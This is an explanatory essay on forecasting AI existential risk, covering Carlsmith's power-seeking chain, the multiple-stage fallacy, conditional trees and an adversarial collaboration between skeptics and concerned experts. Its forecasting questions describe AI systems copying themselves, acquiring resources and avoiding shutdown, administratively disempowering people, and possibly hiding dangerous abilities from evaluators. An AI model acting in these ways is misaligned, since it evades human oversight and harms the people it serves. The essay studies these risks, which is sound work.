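Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, later asked 21 of them about the same premises. They answered alone in September 2022, then discussed the questions as a team, joined by some other superforecasters. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of their final forecasts from May 2023. The last two columns below show the running products of the answers.

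| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, product so far | Superforecasters, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Their estimates of the chance that power-seeking AI will do $1 trillion of damage by 2070 are close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. They disagree much more about the next step, where Carlsmith's probability is eight times as high. As with the AGI medians from the 2022 tournament, most of the disagreement is about what would happen after AI became dangerous.

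The last premise accounts for a further factor of 2.4. Carlsmith regards it as largely a matter of ethics, since it concerns how bad a future run by such systems would be. No event before 2070 could settle that, so the premise isn't really a forecast. The disagreement over it is real, but forecasters have no special advantage in resolving it.

Finding the disagreement didn't resolve it. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' arguments and said they hadn't persuaded him much, although their lower estimates made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view.

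The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. As with the tournament medians, this mismatch doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. In the first round, the product of the medians (0.9%) was higher than the median overall estimate (0.3%).

The choice of average matters a lot for chains, because small differences at each step multiply into large differences in the final estimate. The median of the twelve reviewers' overall estimates is about 3%, but the mean is about 17%, and Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates account for most of that mean. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argued that "means are misleading" when the conditional probabilities in a chain are this uncertain, and gave a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Critics replied that the right figure was the ordinary mean of the same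 results, 9.7%. They have a good case if the aim is a single probability, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 50% should bet as though it were 25%. The median better describes what a typical respondent believes.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued against this way of estimating probabilities altogether. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an explainer on his argument, uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

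Silver's 2% may have been reasonable in August, but it was a mistake to assume that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the others. Yudkowsky put this error "first and foremost" in a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). People know that they should assume the earlier steps have happened, but they change their picture of the world less than they would if they had watched those steps happen.

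Forecasters can greatly underestimate the chance of a disaster if they ignore how each step changes the odds of the next. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI developers and regulators are careless. If they are careless, each of three steps towards a disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Each step considered alone is 50% likely, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5%. But the first step would be evidence of carelessness, so if it happens, the second is 82% likely. If both happen, the third is 89% likely. The chance of all three is 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

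A chain can also leave out routes to the same outcome. Trump, for instance, won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth stage. And because people tend to choose middling probabilities, anyone who keeps adding steps can make almost any event look unlikely.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares used this last point against Carlsmith's 5%. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. The 5% lies between the two. Soares's own quick guesses came to 69% with the six premises and 77% with a three-premise version. He took the difference as a sign that he had partly fallen for the fallacy himself.

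Soares also showed that the estimated risk depends heavily on whether the chain lists conditions for catastrophe or for survival. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers address the problem seriously and competently. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which would leave a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares was illustrating the method and didn't endorse the numbers.) Moderate uncertainty about each condition therefore produces a very high risk here, although it produces a low one in Carlsmith's chain.

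Some respondents' answers support the objection. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 43.5%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Most of the superforecasters' overall estimates in the first round roughly match the product of their answers. Where the two clearly differ, the overall estimate is more often higher than the product. One superforecaster's probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, but their overall estimate was 5%. These people may have been counting catastrophes that bypass some of the premises, or they may not have believed the numbers they had just given.

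### Replies to the objection

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, since it follows from their definition. If the answer is too low, the person either set some probabilities too low or left out other routes to the outcome. Carlsmith accepts that both are possible, but has replied that some outcomes really do require many things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. A direct guess can hide how many separate things a claim requires. Under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that he didn't see giving up on decomposition as a solution.

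On missing routes, he told Soares that he doubted they made up more than half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most double his 5%, which would still be far below 77%. Adding routes carries its own danger, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Someone who lists many ways for a thing to happen, and slightly overestimates each, can make it look much too likely. (Psychologists have studied related errors as the conjunction fallacy and unpacking effects.)

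Carlsmith deals with correlated steps by making their common cause a separate step. If Trump's chances at every stage depended on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a good forecaster would ask about that directly. For AI, Carlsmith suggested the speed of progress and the general competence of society's response as possible common causes. This seems right, but the forecaster then needs a tree with a branch for each answer, which is less simple than a chain.

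There is little evidence on whether chains make forecasts worse in practice. niplav (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 questions that resolved after its training data ended. Its average logarithmic score was −0.439 when it answered directly and −0.206 when it broke each question into steps and multiplied. Scores closer to zero are better, so the chains did better, although niplav had given a 75% chance to the opposite result. However, the direct prompt let GPT-4 write only a number, while the other prompt had it reason in writing first. Any downward bias from multiplying would also have improved the chains' score if most of the questions resolved as no. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the chain from the effect of thinking for longer.

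The fallacy is a more serious problem for the 5% as a forecast than for the chain as a way of comparing people. If two people's products are too low by the same factor, the ratio between them is still correct. But the bias may differ from person to person. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 1.5 times the product of his probabilities, while Garfinkel's equals the product of his own. Their overall estimates therefore differ by a factor of about 160, compared with 108 for their products, and the extra factor of 1.5 doesn't come from any of the six premises.

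### Disagreeing about the structure

Kokotajlo gave a higher probability than Garfinkel on all six premises. They may disagree about each premise separately, or one broader disagreement, perhaps about how competently people respond to danger, may explain several of the differences. The table would look the same either way, because people filling in a chain can express their views only through its steps.

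Soares thinks there is only a narrow range of capability in which an AI system could do $1 trillion of damage without being able to kill everyone, so for him high-impact failures and disempowerment are almost a single event. Carlsmith separates them because he thinks the world may well have time to respond in between. In the chain, Soares gives both premises 95%, while Carlsmith gives 65% to high-impact failures and 40% to disempowerment. A reader could tell from these probabilities that Soares is more pessimistic, but not that he doubts there will be a stage between the two premises.

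Other reviewers also wanted to change the structure. Neel Nanda would have added a separate step for warning shots, which are early failures that alarm people without destroying them. Eli Lifland wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a safe state, because he thought asking only how it could reach a catastrophe led them to underestimate the risk. Both still gave probabilities for all six premises, and their objections to the structure can't be seen in those numbers.

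Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, proposes letting people build their own trees. Molly, who developed the idea with Rajashree Agrawal, argues that people who disagree often think in different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to understand the world. Someone who thinks in terms of institutional competence may see two questions about how governments would handle two crises as almost the same question, while to someone else both may matter separately. Two people would each write a tree and put their own probabilities on the other's tree, then discuss where their answers differ.

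Suppose two forecasters, Maya and Leon, both give a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The only node in Maya's tree is whether the United States and China will have an AI treaty with inspections in force by 2035. Leon's is whether, by the same year, a method for detecting deception in AI models will pass a test that experts have agreed on in advance. Both give each event a 50% chance and think the two are independent.

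| Probability of a catastrophe | Maya | Leon |
|---|---|---|
| If the treaty is in force | 2% | 10% |
| If it is not | 18% | 10% |
| If the detection method passes | 10% | 2% |
| If it does not | 10% | 18% |

Suppose a researcher had instead given them a shared tree about a third event that neither considers important. Both would have put 10% on each branch, and they would have seemed to agree. When they exchange their own trees, each finds that the event the other considers most important doesn't change their own forecast. There is a 50% chance that exactly one of the two events will happen. If only the treaty does, Maya's forecast will be 2% and Leon's 18%. If only the detection method succeeds, these numbers will be reversed.

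The exchange works here because I gave Maya and Leon views that fit neatly into yes-or-no questions.

Real views may not, and someone may also put equal numbers on both branches because they have never thought about the event. Molly hopes that in such cases people will add the missing node to their own trees.

Soares and Carlsmith came close to trying this. Soares filled in Carlsmith's chain and offered his own three conditions for survival in return. Carlsmith didn't assign them probabilities, but he identified the point in dispute, which was whether humanity needs all three. If survival is certain when all three hold and impossible otherwise, its probability is 22.5%. If humanity still has an even chance when at least one fails, the probability is 61%. Comparing probabilities for the three conditions would not have revealed this disagreement, because it concerns what happens when one of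 them fails.

Molly and Agrawal have tried only part of the idea. At the forecasting conference Manifest in 2023, half the people in a room wrote crux questions and the other half judged how informative they were, but the participants didn't exchange whole trees. Exchanging them would also take a lot of work in a large group. If each of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers had written a tree and filled in the other eleven, the group would have filled in 132 trees in total, on top of their own.

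## How is a tree built from expert interviews, and are its questions more informative?

In its Conditional Trees study, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more manageable method than having people exchange whole trees. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and came out in August 2024. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people about their own trees and turned the events those people named into forecasting questions. They then asked skeptical superforecasters and worried experts to rate the most promising questions. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, using the 2022 tournament's definition.

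### The interviews

The researchers found 21 experts on AI and existential risk through their funders and their own contacts. They had hoped for a mix of high and low risk estimates, but 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. They added three superforecasters from the tournament to represent lower estimates.

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer explained what a tree was, then asked for the person's probability of extinction and what they thought was driving it. The interviewee then brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. They chose the best one, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. They then did the same for two later dates. The researchers first used 2030, 2050 and 2070 for everyone, but these dates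 didn't suit people who expected AI to advance quickly, so they let interviewees choose their own.

Interviewees had to consider each event at least 10% likely, though they could judge a later event assuming the earlier ones had happened. This rule was meant to keep people away from red flags, but it only partly worked. Interviewers noticed that people still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more likely ones. The standard interview also had no question about the probability of the chosen event. The researchers later regretted this, because value of information can't be calculated without that probability. On average, the events people chose would have multiplied their probability of extinction by 1.9.

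### From ideas to questions

Most of the experts' ideas were too vague to resolve, so staff turned them into 75 questions with specific resolution criteria. One expert had proposed that "APS" systems, the kind in Carlsmith's chain, would exist by 2030. The staff's version resolves yes if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. This makes it clear who decides, but the answer now depends partly on Carlsmith's judgment.

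The writers compared several wordings of each idea. They looked for ways a question could resolve yes without the event the expert had in mind, or no even though it happened, and they adjusted thresholds that made either answer too likely. The final questions can be long. For example, a question about "administrative disempowerment" resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

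### Screening and surveys

Careful forecasts on all 75 questions, at 20 minutes each, would have taken each person 25 hours, which was impractical. Eight superforecasters therefore screened the questions at about a minute each, estimating the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if it happened. The experts had even less time, so five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators, who knew the experts' views well, stood in for them.

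The stand-ins were poor substitutes for the experts on questions resolving by 2030, where their ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own. They did moderately well on the later questions. As a check, the researchers had also included a question drawn at random from the bottom half of the list, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own. The experts rated it second among the seven questions for 2030 that they saw, so they may well have preferred some of the questions that the screening removed.

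The main survey, in July 2023, contained eleven of the interview questions and two popular questions from forecasting platforms. The same eight superforecasters answered all thirteen and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each. They later rated two more interview questions. Eleven experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so only four to six experts rated any one question.

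### What each group found informative

The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. The table shows the five questions that each group found most informative. POM is the percent of maximum VOI, and RR is relative risk, the factor by which a "yes" would multiply a person's probability of extinction.

| Question | By | Superforecasters: POM | P(c) | RR | Experts: POM | P(c) | RR |
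|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | 6% | 23.2 | not asked | | |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 16% | 13.4 | 1.26% | 37% | 1.9 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 33% | 2.5 | 0.64% | 17% | 1.2 |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 38% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 54% | 1.4 |
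| Experts say extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 39% | 1.9 | 0.18% | 25% | 0.8 |
| High AI investment with weak safety efforts | 2070 | 0.54% | 38% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 19% | 4.2 |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 34% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 46% | 1.5 |
| A machine matches graduate students in an exam (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 53% | 1.0 | 4.19% | 60% | 1.4 |

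The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts learned most from questions about whether developers had learned to align AI. If there were no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would become more worried. The superforecasters would become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would take it as a sign that there was no AGI of any kind.

The experts also expected to learn much more from later events. Their average POM was 5.9% for questions resolving after 2030 and 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. The difference was statistically significant (p = .043) and remained when the researchers removed any one question or respondent. If it holds for worried experts in general, they would learn the most from events that are decades away.

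Some of the experts' answers are surprising. They said that administrative disempowerment would nearly double their probability of extinction, although a reader commenting on the study's summary pointed out that such a warning might push governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those experts might not expect this kind of warning to provoke a useful response. In another of the institute's studies, a group that included many of the same people thought that warnings involving mass deaths or large-scale damage would lower the risk.

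Combining the columns also requires care. For any one person, P(c) times relative risk can't exceed 100%, because the product is the share of their total risk that lies on the "yes" branch. But the superforecasters' figures for administrative disempowerment give 16% × 13.4, or 214%. This happens because each column averages the answers of different people, and one person's answer dominates the relative risk here.

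### One respondent's answers

That superforecaster gave a 0.1% probability of extinction and a 0.5% probability of administrative disempowerment, but would raise the probability of extinction to 10% if it happened. We can check what these three numbers imply with the formulas from the section on cruxes. If the event doesn't happen, the probability of extinction falls to

(0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5% ≈ 0.05%

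| | Weight | Probability of extinction | Entropy in bits | Weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | 0.1% | 0.01141 | |
| If it happens | 0.5% | 10% | 0.46900 | 0.00234 |
| If it does not | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.00623 | 0.00620 |

Subtracting the two weighted entropies from today's entropy gives a VOI of about 0.0029 bits, or 25% of the maximum. Red flags usually score poorly, but this one accounts for half of the respondent's 0.1% risk estimate, since 0.5% × 10% is 0.05%.

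The other seven superforecasters thought the event was much more likely, at 18% on average, but their relative risks averaged only about 1. Three of them wouldn't have changed their forecast, and one would have lowered it. Without the outlier, the question's average POM falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%. If that respondent had given the event a probability of 0.05% instead of 0.5%, their own POM would have been about 2.3%.

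McCaslin and colleagues kept the extreme answer in the average because, they argue, such an answer in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That would be more convincing if the respondent had held the view consistently. In the screening round two months earlier, the same person's answers to the disempowerment question gave a POM of 1.8%. Their highest score then was 43%, for the pathogens question, and this fell to 1.2% in the main survey. The researchers finished writing the pathogens question between the two rounds, which could explain that change, but they didn't alter the disempowerment question.

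Other answers were unstable too. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' VOI scores in the two rounds was 0.03. At the screening stage, every superforecaster gave answers that left the revenue question with no value, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. For the later questions, the correlation was 0.99. The top question, about a million deaths, scored well in both rounds, but each time because of a single respondent.

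The researchers drew many simulated samples from the answers to test how much the rankings depended on who happened to take part. The question about shutting down a power-seeking system was the most robust of the superforecasters' later questions, ranking above the others in 87% of comparisons. But no difference between any two questions in the main survey was statistically significant for either group, so the study doesn't establish which question is best. After correction for the number of comparisons, every p-value for the superforecasters was 1, and the lowest for the experts was 0.638.

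### The comparison with popular questions

The study's main result comes from comparing the whole set of interview questions with popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can forecast. Both have hundreds of questions about AI. The researchers chose ten of the most popular that had yes-or-no answers and didn't ask directly about extinction. The superforecasters rated these by the same method they used for the interview questions.

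Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones (p = .025). The interview questions' average POM was about 1.2%, compared with 0.12% for the popular ones. Among later questions, the interview questions were eleven times more informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than all ten popular questions from the platforms.

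However, the platform questions were easy to beat. One is whether a large language model will beat a top chess grandmaster, and another is whether robots will meet the goal of the RoboCup football tournament. People forecast on these questions because they are interesting, and nobody wrote them to help predict human extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that questions deliberately written to be informative should do better. A harder test would compare the tree's questions with informative questions that experts spent an hour writing without a tree. The study had no such comparison, so its result could come from the tree, from the experts' knowledge, or simply from asking for informative questions.

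The interview questions had also been selected in a way that favoured informative ones, while the platform questions had been chosen for their popularity. The two interview questions that the researchers drew at random from the bottom half of the list had POMs of 0.02% and 0.26%, and their average is about the same as that of the platform questions. Most of the 75 questions may therefore be no more informative than the popular ones. But the superforecasters' screening scores for 2030 predicted their later ratings so poorly that the selection may not have helped much.

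The outlier matters less here than in the rankings. Removing only that answer lowers the average for the interview questions to about 0.8%, still more than six times the average for the platform questions. A bigger limitation is that only the skeptical superforecasters made the full comparison. The experts rated just two platform questions, and they found one of them, about a machine matching graduate students, more informative than all but two of the interview questions they saw. Among their later questions, the interview questions' average POM was only about 1.4 times that platform question's score.

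The evidence is stronger that the interviews raised subjects the platforms had neglected. Questions about harm caused by AI made up 20% of the interview set and 7% of the platform set, with each question counted under every topic it touched. One of the researchers also compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the existing platform questions. Those questions captured two of the ideas fully or mostly and another twelve in part. The remaining 17 were mostly or entirely new, including several about how developers would come to see the risks. However, this comparison relied on the judgment of one person, who had helped write the questions in the interview set.

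### Putting the questions into one tree

Ratings of separate questions aren't enough to build a tree with several nodes, because the answer to one may change what another would mean. An outbreak of AI systems seeking power might be more alarming in a world where anyone can make a deadly pathogen. The researchers therefore chose four of the superforecasters' top questions, on disempowerment, pathogens, a million deaths and power-seeking, and described all sixteen combinations of yes and no. Seven superforecasters gave the probability of each combination, making sure that the sixteen added up to 100%, and the probability of extinction in each. These are some of the branches of the resulting tree:

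| Branch | Multiplier | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Before any question resolves | 1 | 0.94% |
| Pathogens and a million deaths: both yes | 6.6 | 6.21% |
| Pathogens and a million deaths: both no | about 0.5 | about 0.5% |
| All four yes | 10.7 | about 10% |
| All four no | 0.3 | about 0.3% |

The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both the pathogens and the deaths questions would resolve yes. This branch contributes 2.82% × 6.21%, or about 0.18 percentage points, which is nearly a fifth of the total risk. Even in the worst case, where all four events happen, these skeptics would on average put the chance of extinction at about 10%, well below the 16.8% the experts gave without assuming any of the events.

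The starting probability of 0.94% is almost four times the average from the main survey. The superforecasters filled in the combinations between February and May 2024, and by then two of them had become more worried. One had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the remaining five hadn't changed their forecasts. The researchers thought that recent events or thinking through the combinations might have changed the two forecasters' minds. The two increases can raise the average to about 0.8% at most, which is still below 0.94%.

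The remainder probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers. They averaged the probabilities of each combination and the probabilities of extinction separately, then multiplied the averages. Suppose one person thinks a branch is 40% likely and carries a 1% risk of extinction, while another thinks it is 2% likely and carries a 30% risk. The branch adds 0.4 points to the first person's total and 0.6 to the second's, an average of 0.5. Multiplying the separate averages gives 21% × 15.5%, or about 3.3 points. A group's tree can therefore show a higher risk than the average of its members' own totals if the people who find a branch most alarming also think it least likely.

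Adding more questions would soon have made the tree unmanageable, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Using all thirteen questions from the main survey would have produced 8,192 combinations. With two probabilities per combination and a minute for each probability, one person would have needed more than 270 hours to give them all.

Filling in the combinations was so laborious that the researchers didn't ask the experts to do it. For the experts, the study presents a diagram of three separate questions, with different people answering each. The diagram shows, for example, that the experts' probability of extinction would fall by about 40% if no developer had to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050. But it doesn't show what they would think if that happened after an administrative disempowerment in 2030. The study therefore never compares the two groups on one complete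 tree, so readers can't trace the groups' disagreement from branch to branch.

### Cost and later uses

The interviews took 24 hours of participants' time, the screening took the superforecasters about 10 more hours, and the main survey would have taken them about 35 hours if they followed the instructions. The staff had to write 75 questions, most of which did not get past the screening. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and suggest that language models or paid crowds could do some of the work. They found that experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards.

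No one seems to have published a replication of the comparison with platform questions. The institute has run an experiment with conditional trees on baseball games, whose outcomes are known much sooner. McCaslin and colleagues also put the ultimate question and four of the interview questions on Metaculus to see whether a larger crowd would agree with the study. Hardly anyone has traded on the matching play-money market, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*. Dai and colleagues have since used movements in market prices instead of people's own estimates of what they would learn, but language models wrote their questions.

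Other researchers have adopted parts of the method. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a procedure from RAND and Metaculus, breaks a policy question into the forces that drive it and concentrates on those that are both important and uncertain. Its announcement compares this focus to value of information. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which developed the procedure, has since closed. In a study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute described thirteen abilities that language models might gain. The median expert put the annual risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained some of these abilities.

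Research on nuclear war has taken the method furthest. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) combined interviews with surveys of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. They asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and included "if-then" questions, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Presenting our prediction partnerships at PAX sapiens*.

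In a later study by Open Nuclear Network (2026) and the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, forecasters put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3%. They would raise this to 3.4% if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region, and lower it to 1.1% if it didn't. If these figures are consistent with each other, as one person's would be, they imply a chance of deployment of about 9% and a POM of about 1.7%. That is close to the score of the superforecasters' third-best AI question, and the deployment question will resolve within about four years.

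## What did skeptics and worried experts find when they looked for cruxes together?

In the Conditional Trees study, skeptics and worried experts rated questions separately. The Forecasting Research Institute also brought the two sides together in an *adversarial collaboration*. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced this term, according to the forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe a method in which opposing scientists design decisive tests together. No such test can show whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so the institute's participants looked for cruxes instead, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030.

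### How the study worked

Rosenberg and colleagues ran the study in April and May 2023 and released their report in March 2024. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025. The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved them.

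The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The skeptics began by reading essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts. The two groups then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarize the other's views and suggest cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

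Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into 33 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The staff also developed four questions for participants to study for an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of a catastrophe if the event happened.

### Did the discussion change anyone's mind?

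The skeptics' median probability of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised theirs, four lowered theirs, one made no change and one corrected a typing error.

Much of the movement had little to do with the other side's arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried cited this reaction or the regulation they now expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one had come to think that an AI might take over without wiping people out, partly because of the forum discussions. Another had found that early humans' record of driving related species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought,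 and the third gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that made forecasts in April and May without talking to the other side, so it is harder to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the discussion.

One skeptic raised their forecast tenfold after noticing an inconsistency in it. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, but anyone who expects their forecast to rise on average should raise it now.

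Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the two groups still disagreed. The first was that the groups hadn't engaged properly with each other. Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results had suspected this, since many participants may not have encountered the main arguments for AI risk before.

At the end of the new study, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists were similar. As arguments against concern, both groups wrote that killing everyone is hard, that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. As arguments for concern, both wrote that alignment is a difficult technical problem and that competition may make developers careless. The skeptics were much more likely than the worried group to include the need for caution about unlikely disasters among the good arguments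 for concern.

The report's summary calls this "moderate" evidence against the first explanation, while its conclusion calls it "strong." "Moderate" seems fairer, because people can list an opponent's arguments without understanding why anyone finds them convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood their arguments. The concerned group also spent less than half as much time on the project as the skeptics did.

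Small changes of mind are also common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, and 24% reported no shift. For the remaining 41% or so, the answer was complicated. Some of these scholars said they had learned when each side's theory holds.

### The best convergent crux

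The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which Alice thinks a catastrophe is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 40% likely. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would remove 99% of their disagreement.

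None of the study's questions came close to this for the typical pair. The best one was about ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced models could make workable plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The median skeptic put the chance at 1% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

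With 11 people on each side, there are 121 possible pairs of opponents. Percent of maximum VOD (POM VOD) is the share of a disagreement that the answer to a question is expected to remove. The median pair by this measure was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
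| Probability of a catastrophe today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap should shrink by 5.35%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. But 5.35% is the POM VOD, which measures disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and they seem to have applied it to a gap in percentage points. Weighting the two gaps in the table gives 21.66 points, a reduction of 4.6%. Either way, the expected reduction is only about one point.

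Blake's forecast would barely change whatever the evaluators found. If they found the abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would widen. All the expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which the evaluators don't find them and Yael becomes less worried.

We can also split this gap using the method applied to forecasters A and B in the section on cruxes. If Blake and Yael agreed on the probability that evaluators will find the abilities, the gap would shrink by only about 0.9 of its 22.7 points, or about 4%.

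The question would narrow the disagreement more for some other pairs. Flint, a skeptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, while Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55%. Without the finding, Riley's probability of a catastrophe would fall from 30% to 24%, and the POM VOD for this pair is 23%. Participants answered the question both quickly and in depth, and one version or the other was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, compared with seven for the runner-up.

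Participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Gus, a skeptic, would rise from 0.5% to 5%, because it would suggest that people were building systems they would struggle to control. Ume, a concerned participant, would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a misaligned system with these abilities would probably either cause a catastrophe or be clever enough to hide the abilities, so one that openly demonstrated them was probably aligned. Zoe, another concerned participant, would be slightly reassured that people were running such good evaluations.

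They also pictured different events. Blake's 15% was high for a skeptic, but Blake was thinking of testers pressuring a model until it behaved suspiciously, and would have given a much lower probability to a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. James, another skeptic, noted that a model might have all three abilities only in a very weak form. Some of the apparent disagreement about what the finding would mean may therefore come from how the question was worded.

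### What each group wanted to know

The table below gives median scores for some of the other questions, with the evaluators' question for comparison. Negative values of POM VOD mark divergent cruxes.

| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Skeptics' POM VOI | Concerned group's POM VOI | POM VOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% | 0.57% |
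| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% | 5.35% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0.00% | 2.43% | −10.33% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% | 2.11% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% | −1.95% |
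| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 0.02% | 8.93% | −5.34% |

The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether researchers were solving the alignment problem. The skeptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in real examples of AI systems seeking power, because they doubted that an AI could kill everyone or would try to. The superforecasters in the Conditional Trees study similarly preferred questions about concrete harm.

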